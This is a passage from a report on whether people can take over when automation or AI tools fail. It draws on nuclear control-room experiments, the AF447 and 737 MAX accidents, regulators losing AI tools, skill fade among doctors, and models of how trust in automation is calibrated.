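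*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues) describes two experiments by the NRC and the University of Central Florida in a simulated reactor control room. The participants had never operated a nuclear plant. Each played one reactor operator in a crew of three, and researchers played the other two crew members from a script. They followed a modified emergency procedure for a loss of all AC power. At each step, a computerised procedure system gave its own assessment, such as whether a valve was open. Participants also had to watch 12 gauges and tap any that fell below 20%.

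In one experiment, 45 participants were to work through 25 steps twice. In one session, the automation waited for their approval at each step. In the other, it went ahead unless they overrode it within a set time. With the time limit, they responded faster (an average of 7.3 seconds, compared with 8.8) but rated the time pressure higher (28 out of 100, compared with 19). Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time left to override may have added to the pressure.

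The other experiment had 31 participants and 45 steps, and the automation gave wrong information at six of them. Participants got 97% of the steps right when approving a change in power and 94% when checking a control or instrument, but only 83% on detection steps, which required watching one gauge for five minutes at a time. They responded to 58% of the drops on the 12 background gauges. They rated their overall workload at only about 17 out of 100, so overload probably doesn't explain the misses. Watkins and colleagues suspect that too little work may be a bigger problem than too much in highly automated control rooms.

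The scores also show roughly how often participants caught the automation's errors. The automation was wrong on two of the 17 checks, so a participant who always agreed with it would have scored 88%. An average of 94% means participants caught at least half of the errors. On power changes, where they only had to see whether a number was above 50, they caught at least 70%.

Watkins and colleagues also report that participants depended on the automation for 94% of checks and 97% of power changes. These figures are misleading because, for both tasks, their formula for dependence is the same as the one for accuracy. It counts a participant who correctly rejected the automation's advice as having depended on it.

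These experiments are better evidence about noticing errors than about the rest of takeover. The researchers removed the simulator's physics to give every participant the same experience, so participants could not tell from the plant's behaviour whether an action had worked. The automation made mistakes but never failed completely. It was also wrong far more often than reactor automation should be, and operators who rarely see a failure may be less ready for one. Earlier studies in the series found that workload responses were broadly similar in former operators and novices, but Watkins and colleagues caution that the results on trust may not carry over to operators.

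Researchers at the Halden project in Norway study licensed operators in realistic simulators. Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau (2010) compared a control-room display that showed what the automation was doing with one that didn't. According to Watkins and colleagues' summary, the more transparent display improved operators' awareness and trust but not their overall performance. It also made them worse at detecting plant disturbances, possibly because they had too much to watch. Nystad, Kaarstad and McDonald (2019) found that operators under a high workload may misdiagnose odd instrument readings because they stick to one explanation.

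Bye, who works on the Halden project, distinguishes two kinds of transparency, and the distinction may explain why such displays don't always help. The first shows how the automation works internally, which he thinks is probably impossible for AI. The second shows what the automation is for and why it reached a conclusion, which he considers more achievable. The second is also more useful during a takeover, because the operator's task is to control the plant, not repair the software.

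Professional crews may cope better than the laboratory results suggest. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports finding no lumberjack effect among operators tested in a nuclear simulator. The evidence for the effect is therefore stronger for simple laboratory tasks than for control rooms. However, operators in a simulator expect something to happen, so the study can't show how they would perform after months of uneventful monitoring.

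Giving operators more to do might help. Adaptive automation does more or less of the work depending on, for example, how busy the operator is. A review for the NRC found that it helped operators recognise automation failures and recover from them, although the research was limited. Bye suggests, as "a wild idea", that a language model could give operators good and bad advice in random order so that they have to stay active. This might work in training, but in a real emergency operators would have to spend scarce time sorting the bad advice from the good.

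### What the NRC asks applicants to show

NUREG-0711 isn't legally binding, and it dates from 2012, before today's AI tools, but it deals with takeover in some detail.

The applicant first lists the functions that keep the plant safe and producing power, then assigns each one to people, automation or both, giving a technical reason for every choice. If a function requires action within seconds of a pump stopping, for example, it should probably be automatic, because operators are unlikely to recognise the problem and respond that quickly. Good reasons to leave a function to people include that it needs human judgment and that it keeps operators involved, so they know what is going on if they have to take over.

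When an applicant assigns a function to automation, it should also consider the operators' responsibility to monitor that function, detect its failure and assume manual control. The NRC wants applicants to consider these responsibilities together, because a crew that could back up any one automatic system might be unable to back up four at once.

The applicant then analyses the tasks, including recognising failed automation and carrying out a backup response. For each task, it estimates the workload and the time required, and lists the alarms, information and controls that operators need. The analysis also covers the time available, which the time test compares with the time required.

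The applicant then tests the complete design in a simulator with real crews. The people running the test should have had no part in the design. Crews should resemble the people who will run the plant, such as licensed operators, and the applicant shouldn't choose them because they are known to perform well. The simulator should reproduce the plant's behaviour, the delays in its data and the look of its screens. The applicant specifies in advance what counts as a pass for each scenario.

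Scenarios should include control-system failures, including one in which a common-cause failure disables the control system during an accident. Together, they should cover every step of takeover, from detecting a problem to getting feedback on the response, and include taking manual control from automatic systems. Some should present operators with a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period. The NRC warns applicants not to rely too heavily on textbook accidents or on scenarios they expect to end well.

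This is a demanding test, but it can't reproduce the months of normal running that may come before a real failure. A crew in a simulator validation test knows that something will probably go wrong within hours, so it will watch the screens more closely than on an ordinary shift. A pass is therefore stronger evidence that operators can diagnose and correct a failure than that they would notice it in time.

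The main technical basis for the NRC's guidance on dividing tasks dates from 1983, the same year as Bainbridge's paper, and is much older than the guide itself. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role ...* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), written by five NRC staff members, reviews the research published since then. It finds that many of the newer methods are qualitative and descriptive, so an applicant can use them to explain a division of tasks but not necessarily to predict how well it will work.

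For decades, designers deciding how to divide tasks between humans and machines started from Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what each does better. Fitts gave humans the advantage in judgment, improvisation and recognising patterns, and machines the advantage in speed, repetition and calculation. Dickerson and colleagues point out that AI now matches or beats people at some tasks on the human side of the list. They suggest that the division may need to change with the situation as the plant runs, instead of being fixed at the design stage.

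A changing division of tasks between operators and automation creates a new problem for takeover, because operators have to know what they are responsible for at any moment. According to Dickerson and colleagues, an earlier evaluation found the NRC's guidance adequate for reviewing how operators monitor adaptive automation and detect its failures, but inadequate on what should trigger a change in the division of tasks and how operators' roles then change. Dickerson and colleagues propose using simulators and language models to improve the methods, but have not yet done this work.

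### Air France 447

In aviation, trained crews may have only minutes to take control when automation fails, and they do not always succeed. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speed data. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

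According to the final report of France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), the crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the co-pilots took the controls within seconds. The crew also realised that the speed readings were unreliable. The aircraft was still flying normally at that point, and holding roughly the same pitch and engine power would have kept it safe.

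Instead, the pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall, so they never made the inputs needed to recover.

The stall warning made it harder to tell whether an action was working. At very low measured speeds, the system treated its data as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose enough for the warning to start again. A pilot who judged by the warning alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

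The co-pilots were qualified airline pilots, but they had not trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings on similar aircraft and flown on safely, which shows that intervention often works. However, a safety argument that relies on the crew also has to account for the crews that fail.

The blocked probes were a separate problem from the crew's ability to take over. Airlines had already reported similar incidents, and Air France had begun to replace that model of probe. Better probes might have prevented the emergency regardless of how well the crew could fly by hand.

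### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation on Air France 447 stopped and left the pilots in control, whereas on the Boeing 737 MAX it kept working on false data and the pilots had to overcome it. Two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Bye cites these accidents as an example of what can happen when faith in technology leads to people being overlooked.

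Both aircraft had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. In each accident a single sensor gave a false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and the software pushed it down again.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. The company assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and correct the problem, using the controls and, if necessary, a procedure they already knew for switching off the motor that adjusts the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in a September 2019 report. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the software push the nose down, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause this in flight. In the accidents, that failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed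 and altitude, so the pilots had to identify the problem among several warnings that were absent from the test.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee. Federal guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. Using an assumed response time can let a design pass a timing test that it would fail with measured times.

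The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the tail motor and reached their destination with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Takeover was therefore possible, but a crew's chances can depend heavily on having someone free to think while the others fly, and designers can't count on a spare pilot.

By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, had reminded airlines of the procedure. The crew switched off the motor, but they had left the engines at take-off power, and at the resulting speed the force of the air on the tail made it extremely hard to move by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew had recognised enough of the problem to choose the prescribed action but could not complete the takeover. American and French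 investigators later argued that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to control the speed.

Several causes had nothing to do with takeover. Boeing let MCAS act on one sensor when the aircraft had two, and increased how far the software could move the tail during development. On the Lion Air aircraft, the faulty sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. Boeing's decision to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals did affect takeover, because it made the failure harder to understand once it had begun.

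The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the training. MCAS now compares the readings from the two sensors and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly or with more force than the pilots can counter. Pilots also have to practise in a simulator before they fly the aircraft.

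## Can reviewers finish an assessment without the AI tool?

A reviewer whose AI tool fails usually has weeks or months to respond, and can often ask for more time, whereas the pilots of the 737 MAX had minutes to overcome a fault. For the reviewer, takeover means redoing the tool's analysis by hand and finishing the assessment well enough to support a decision. Whether that is possible still depends on the time required and the time available, but the agency has to count both in staff hours.

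A tool may become unusable because its owner or a government withdraws it, or because someone finds a fault in it. A withdrawal doesn't affect the quality of finished work, so reviewers only have to complete the rest. A fault is worse because they also have to recheck findings they have accepted, perhaps including some that support past decisions.

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost an AI tool at short notice in early 2026. On February 27, after a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's language model, Claude (Chew and Yang, 2026). He called for a six-month phase-out, but the FDA's parent department cut off its staff's main access to Claude the following Monday, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. Elsa, the FDA's own assistant, ran on Claude a little longer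 and then moved to Google's Gemini.

An FDA employee told NOTUS anonymously that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and that HHS's ban on Claude would wipe out 18 months of effort. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* confirmed that staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, so nobody found out whether they could have finished assessments without AI. But reviewers lost Claude within days, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

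Regulatory Focus (2025) reported that, according to the FDA's commissioner, Elsa cut one reviewer's task from two or three days to six minutes. This is a single anecdote, but if it is accurate, a reviewer who did ten such tasks a month with the tool would need 20 to 30 working days to do them without it.

### What reviewers need to carry on

To finish an assessment by hand, reviewers need five things, and an agency can lose any of them without noticing:

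- Practised skill fades when the tool does the routine comparisons. It also leaves with people who retire, if their successors learned the job with the tool.
- Source documents become hard to find if the agency files only the tool's summaries, or keeps no record of which version of a submission the tool read.
- Conventional analysis codes, the established programs that calculate things like temperatures and pressures, go out of use when licences lapse or when the last person who can set up a calculation moves on.
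- Written procedures go out of date once every step assumes that the tool has already done the one before.
- Staff hours disappear when managers cut or reassign the posts that the tool seemed to make unnecessary.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe that lost much of its skill by relying on software. For seven years, the software had calculated how clients' buildings and machinery lost value and had produced the tax reports. The accountants remained legally responsible for those reports but came to submit them without checking, because the software worked. In 2015 managers decided to retire it to simplify the firm's IT. The replacement could do neither task, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

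Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. The old software had been making one adjustment automatically, and the accountants hadn't known it was needed.

As a precaution, the firm had chosen one accountant to attend outside training and pass the knowledge on. It only encouraged the others to attend and never assessed their skills. The chosen accountant disliked the decision to retire the software and left soon afterwards, and the firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to correct the reports. Its accountants then relearned the work from old client records, the software's manual, tax law and compulsory courses, and their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017.

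Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied one firm and relied on interviews, without testing anyone's skill before or after. Still, the firm's work resembles regulatory review more closely than flying does. It consists of documents and calculations, the people who sign are accountable, and errors can take months to surface. The software was also reliable throughout, which was part of the problem.

### Ten open reviews

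Staff hours can quickly become the main obstacle, as an invented example shows. A branch of a regulator completes 40 reviews a year at 400 hours each, which takes 16,000 hours, or ten reviewers working 1,600 hours each. An AI tool cuts each review to 150 hours, so the branch needs only 6,000 hours a year and shrinks to four reviewers. The tool's owner then withdraws it while ten reviews are half finished.

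With the tool, the four reviewers would have finished all ten assessments in about six weeks. Finishing the remaining half of each by hand would take 2,000 hours, or almost four months. If the tool was faulty and the reviewers had to start again, they would need 4,000 hours, or seven and a half months. These figures assume they work as fast as the branch did before it had the tool. If they are out of practice and take a quarter longer, starting again would take more than nine months.

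Four reviewers can complete 16 reviews a year by hand, but 40 new applications arrive, so the branch would fall behind by two reviews a month even if it started with none open. Other branches may also have to wait if they share its reviews, as they do in an NRC power uprate.

The regulator can at least postpone its decisions, and a late decision is usually safer than a bad approval. But applicants will complain about the delay, and the quickest way to clear the backlog is to accept the tool's earlier findings without rechecking them.

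### Stein's analysis of slow review

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), a paper for a July conference, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, examines how AI affects nuclear review over months and years. Most research on automation bias comes from settings where people have seconds or minutes to respond. Stein argues that slow review avoids some of the dangers found in those settings but has others.

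There is modest evidence that deliberation protects reviewers from the time pressure that pushes people into quick, intuitive judgments. Stein cites experiments on risky choices in which time pressure affected decisions involving losses but had little effect on those involving only gains. He concludes that extra time helps only if reviewers use it to reason independently.

A nuclear application may pass through preliminary analysis, technical review, management oversight and, for novel issues, independent verification, which gives the agency several chances to catch a mistake. But if all the reviewers start from the same AI summary, they can all miss what it omits. Stein also cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. One likely reason is that each person assumes somebody else has checked.

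Writing down their reasons makes reviewers engage with the evidence and gives others something to challenge. A colleague can also use those reasons to take over a half-finished assessment. If a reviewer has pasted in the tool's reasoning, the record looks just as complete, but the colleague can't tell which parts a person has checked.

Stein expects these protections to weaken gradually. Reviewers who have seen a tool perform well for a year may come to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. They may also stop reading submissions in full, since nuclear submissions are long and dense and the tool already checks them for completeness. If the tool does the routine checks, staff also lose the practice that kept them skilled. The agency may still complete as many reviews as before, so its managers see no sign of the loss. An agency that tests human oversight when it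 introduces a tool may therefore learn little about oversight two years later.

Nuclear regulators already have guidance on takeover, such as NUREG-0711, but they apply it to the companies they regulate. Stein wants them to apply the same discipline to their own reviews. The NRC would then have to show, for example, that its staff could finish a power uprate review without SimplifAI.

Direct evidence from regulators is scarce. Few have used AI in reviews on a large scale or for long, and Stein describes his contribution as anticipatory. His source for the loss of review skills is a 2010 article on complacency and bias among users of automation, not a study of regulators. His account of what happens over months is plausible and fits the accounting firm's case well, but nobody has yet measured it at a regulator.

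### Skill fade among doctors who use AI

The strongest evidence that people get worse at a task after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen and ran only on randomly scheduled days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, so that doctors could get used to it. All 19 doctors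 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

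But the patients had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists. The study included 795 examinations from before the AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex but not for unrecorded differences. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) notes that the study also lacked data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can affect how much they find.

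The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Many randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, but doctors using it here found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. Chance could explain that gap. If it doesn't, either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

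Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the decline is a change of habit and might reverse quickly once they stop using AI.

A Norwegian trial tested something close to that. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish rates.

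| Study | Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. But the experienced doctors' result is also compatible with a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors did find more with AI, but on average they reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

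The two designs also correspond to different situations for a regulator. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, like reviewers who use a tool on only some applications. The Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether, as reviewers would if their tool were withdrawn. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and disappear some time after the AI is removed. That would help staff take over, but even a temporary decline could affect the reviews that were open when the tool was withdrawn.

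Other studies are more reassuring than the Polish one but also have weaknesses. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors may have improved with experience over that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent.

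Skill fade after AI use is therefore plausible but not yet established, even in the field that has studied it most. Colonoscopy is also a poor guide to how fast reviewers might lose their skills, because spotting a growth on a moving image takes constant attention, while a reviewer has to remember what a safety analysis should contain and reason about what is missing.

### The UK's sandbox findings

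Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) discussed the question of skills in *Regulatory sandboxing*, its April 2026 report on a seven-month sandbox project. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed innovation together before anyone makes a formal decision about it. The project covered two uses of AI: reading X-ray images of welds and characterising nuclear waste.

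For the welds, AI would sort the images into cleared and defective. A qualified radiographer would review all the images with serious defects but only a sample of the cleared ones. This would give the radiographer little practice at finding defects that have not already been flagged, a skill they would need if the AI became unavailable.

One of the waste applications would use AI to identify particular items for sorting, backed by a separate radiation check. According to ONR, the existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong category, while the AI's detection performance is about 80%. The site's manual sorting skills are therefore worth keeping, at least until the AI system matches them.

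ONR concluded that safety cases for AI will have to consider how growing reliance on it could affect staff's skills in the short and long term. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation or system is safe enough for a stated use.) ONR considers this especially important where people keep the final decision, and where someone must step in to prevent harm if the AI is unavailable. It also found that companies and regulators need to combine knowledge of AI with a deep understanding of the job the AI is doing. It considers subject experts still crucial because someone has to validate and monitor the system, review its outputs by hand and override them when necessary.

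These conclusions came from workshops, not from tests of anyone's skills, and ONR stresses that they are not a formal regulatory position. It didn't specify how a company should measure skill retention or how much loss would be acceptable. The conclusion about skill retention applies to safety cases, which the companies write. ONR supports trials of language models in its own regulatory work, but a chatbot that helps an inspector read documents would not normally have a safety case, so nobody would have to consider how it affects the inspector's skills unless ONR creates some other requirement.

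### Keeping the ability to work by hand

Stein recommends that agencies carry out selected review tasks without AI on a fixed schedule, much as airlines train pilots on deliberate automation failures. If the invented branch above did one review in ten by hand, its yearly workload would rise from 6,000 hours to 7,000. It would lose a tenth of the time the tool saves and need a fifth reviewer. Each reviewer would then do the equivalent of slightly less than one full review a year by hand.

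Nobody knows whether manual exercises are enough to maintain reviewers' skills. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, yet their detection rate in unaided examinations fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent practice didn't prevent it. Manual exercises may work better if someone assesses the results, since the Polish researchers suspect that the doctors lost motivation and focus as well as skill.

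An agency also has to choose between live and closed cases. A live application produces a review the agency needs anyway, but the applicant waits longer for it. A closed case delays nobody and lets a supervisor compare the result with the earlier review, but all the time spent on it is extra work. Closed cases seem better for testing whether staff can still do the work, and live ones for keeping them in practice with little extra work.

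Practice is of little use if reviewers no longer have the materials they need. Stein wants agencies to keep the underlying data, the traditional analysis tools and the manual procedures available. Agencies would have to pay for software that staff rarely open, and have someone run it often enough to know that it still works. The accounting firm was lucky that it could still open old client records in an offline version of its retired software. Reviewers who lose access to an online chatbot may have no such archive, so the agency should save the tool's findings and their sources in its own files during the assessment.

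Switching to another AI tool, as the FDA did, is quicker than returning to manual work. But the new tool may make different mistakes, so what reviewers have learned about the old one's weaknesses may no longer apply. To find out whether the replacement is good enough, the agency will need people who can do some of the work by hand.

Qualification requirements would make these skills a condition of the job. Stein proposes requiring reviewers to understand where an AI tool is likely to go wrong, just as they must understand the limits of a safety-analysis code. A regulator could go further and require them to complete an assessment without AI before signing one that used it, and to repeat this every few years. New reviewers would take longer to qualify, and some experienced ones might fail. The regulator would also have to qualify several people in each specialism to avoid the position of the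 accounting firm, which relied on one expert who then left.

Staff hours are the hardest of the five to protect. If the invented branch kept all ten reviewers in case the tool failed, it would save no staff, though it could use the spare time for deeper reviews. To keep some of the savings, it could retain only one or two extra people and decide in advance which applications would have to wait. Applicants should know the plan before the tool fails, so that reviewers aren't under pressure to rush when it does.

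## How does trust in a model's output form and change?

The accountants in northern Europe stopped checking their software because it kept working, and a regulator's reviewers could come to treat an AI tool the same way. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how well calibrated their trust is, meaning how closely it matches the tool's reliability for the case at hand. Reviewers let errors through when they trust a poor tool and waste time redoing its work when they distrust a good one.

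### What a reviewer's trust rests on

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See draw on research into trust between people to explain trust in machines. They describe three kinds of information that support trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

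Suppose a reviewer receives a new tool for comparing applications with past cases and has not yet seen its performance. Her manager's announcement explains its purpose, and a short training session covers its process, which is to search the agency's own documents and quote the passages it finds. If she trusts the tool on her first day, she does so largely on faith. A month later she will have seen some of its results, and these will probably affect her trust more. Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), ran two experiments with a simulated process plant and found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

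Knowing how a tool works helps a reviewer interpret its results. Suppose the tool misses a precedent because it can't read scanned tables. If she knows this, she can distrust it on tables and still trust it on text; otherwise, one miss may make her doubt everything it produces. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's parts. In experiments they reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Reviewers may find it harder to distinguish this way with a chatbot, because its good and bad answers appear in the same window and the same tone.

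Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust into three types according to where it comes from, and Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues adopted this model in *Do I Trust a Machine?* (2018). Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on things like the task, the risks and the person's workload. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system, including what the person heard before using it.

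A reviewer who is wary of software in general may still trust the tool with a routine valve replacement, where a mistake would be easy to correct, and trust it less that same afternoon with an application for a novel reactor design. Her learned trust starts with what her colleagues tell her about the tool and changes as she uses it. An agency can do little to change its staff's dispositions, but it sets their workload and decides how much they learn about the tool's errors.

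### From first impression to recovery

A tool's reputation can affect people's trust in it, even when the evidence contradicts that reputation. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but rumours that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. Some people begin with unrealistically high expectations of machines, which researchers call a "perfect automation schema". According to Yu and colleagues, these people lose more trust than others when the machine fails.

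Early experience with a tool has lasting effects on trust. Lee and See report that when automation started out unreliable and then improved, people continued to trust and use it less. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed something similar among people who sorted simulated security alerts with an AI tool. After a run of correct recommendations, some participants gradually came to accept nearly all of them. After an early misleading recommendation, others verified and overrode the tool for the rest of the session, even when it was right. However, Malamas and Koutras give few figures, and because all their participants saw the same alerts in the same order, the order alone can't explain why some became reliant and others sceptical.

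How much an error reduces trust depends partly on whether users can predict it. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged operators' trust more than a large but constant one, since operators could learn to work around the constant fault. If the reviewer's tool always leaves out cases from before 1990, she can look those up herself, but if it occasionally invents a case, she has to check them all.

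Correcting an error may not restore lost trust. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) examined how people react to an adviser's mistakes and found that help from an AI assistant did not significantly change how much trust the adviser lost.

Trust recovers slowly after a fault, and often not completely. Lee and See suggest this may be because operators who have switched to manual control can't see how the automation is performing. The reviewer is in the same position if she stops opening the tool. Its developer may fix the fault in the next version, but she won't see the improvement. She could avoid this by making each comparison herself and then looking at the tool's answer, though she would save no time while doing so.

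### A simple rule for updating trust

Psychologists often model learning from experience with a rule that Rescorla and Wagner developed in 1972 to explain conditioning. Applied to trust, it is:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (observed result − old trust)

Trust runs from 0 to 1. The observed result is 1 if an output was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, also between 0 and 1, sets how far each result moves trust.

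Suppose the reviewer's trust starts at 0.60 and her learning rate is 0.1. A correct output raises her trust to 0.64 (0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40), and a second raises it to 0.676. Each success adds less than the one before because it surprises her less. Once her trust has reached 0.80, an error lowers it to 0.72, and she needs four correct outputs to get it back above 0.80. If she learns the result of every output, her trust will eventually fluctuate around the tool's true accuracy.

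Trust followed accuracy when Yu and colleagues asked people to inspect drinking glasses with the help of four automated monitors, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Participants saw after every decision whether the glass was faulty. After 30 decisions with each monitor, their average trust was highest in the most accurate monitor and lower for each less accurate one. The analysis included only 21 people, but the differences in trust were large.

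Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to rate their trust in an image-recognition aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. Wrong recommendations lowered trust by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points, depending on the circumstances, while correct ones raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. A simple rule that gives failures and successes equal weight produces much the same pattern. Under this rule, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way toward 0 after an error and toward 100 after a success. If trust stands at 75, an error moves it three times as far as a success, because 75 is three times as far from 0 as from 100. Average trust in this experiment ended between 57 and 82, depending on the aid's reliability.

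The simple rule can't explain why equally wrong recommendations lowered trust by different amounts. Among people who had first picked the right image, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong but by only 3.7 if it was right. The reviewer may likewise lose less trust in the tool when she catches an error before the decision than when she catches it afterwards, even though the tool performed no better.

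To give failures extra weight, the rule needs a separate learning rate for them. Suppose the reviewer's rate is 0.3 for errors and still 0.1 for successes. An error then lowers her trust from 0.80 to 0.56, and it takes eight correct outputs to restore it. Her trust in a tool that is right 95% of the time would settle at an average of about 0.86, so she would keep slightly undertrusting it however long she used it.

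In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) estimated how fast 200 people's general trust in an AI changed after right and wrong answers. Over 50 trials, participants judged whether the AI's answer was right, using only the confidence it reported. When the AI was overconfident, trust changed faster after wrong answers (a learning rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29). When it was underconfident, trust changed faster after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14). People seem to learn more from whichever result is more informative, so wrong answers don't always change trust more than right ones.

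Participants also learned to correct for the AI's bias. With the overconfident AI, they correctly judged 55% of its answers in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. But when Li and Steyvers reversed the confidence scores, so that a high score meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never learned to use them well.

The simple rule also implies that trust shifts a little after every result, but people's reported trust often stays the same. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked with an AI, found out whether it had been right, and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate didn't change in 67.3% of trials, and was more likely to change when the result was far from what the person expected. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without reporting it, but those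 whose estimates never changed finished further from the AI's true accuracy than the others did. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) uses a version of the rule in which the learning rate depends on the size of the surprise, which allows for part of this pattern.

### Forty outputs

A reviewer can learn only from the results she observes, and she may observe very few. Suppose the tool produces 40 outputs, each with a 95% chance of being right, and she recognises every error in the outputs she checks. If she checks all 40, her chance of finding no error is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. If she checks only eight, it is about 66%, so she will probably see a perfect record even though each output has a 5% chance of being wrong.

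That record is weak evidence, because a much worse tool could easily produce it:

| Tool's accuracy | Chance of no error in 8 checks | Chance of no error in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 13% |
| 90% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 17% | 0.01% |

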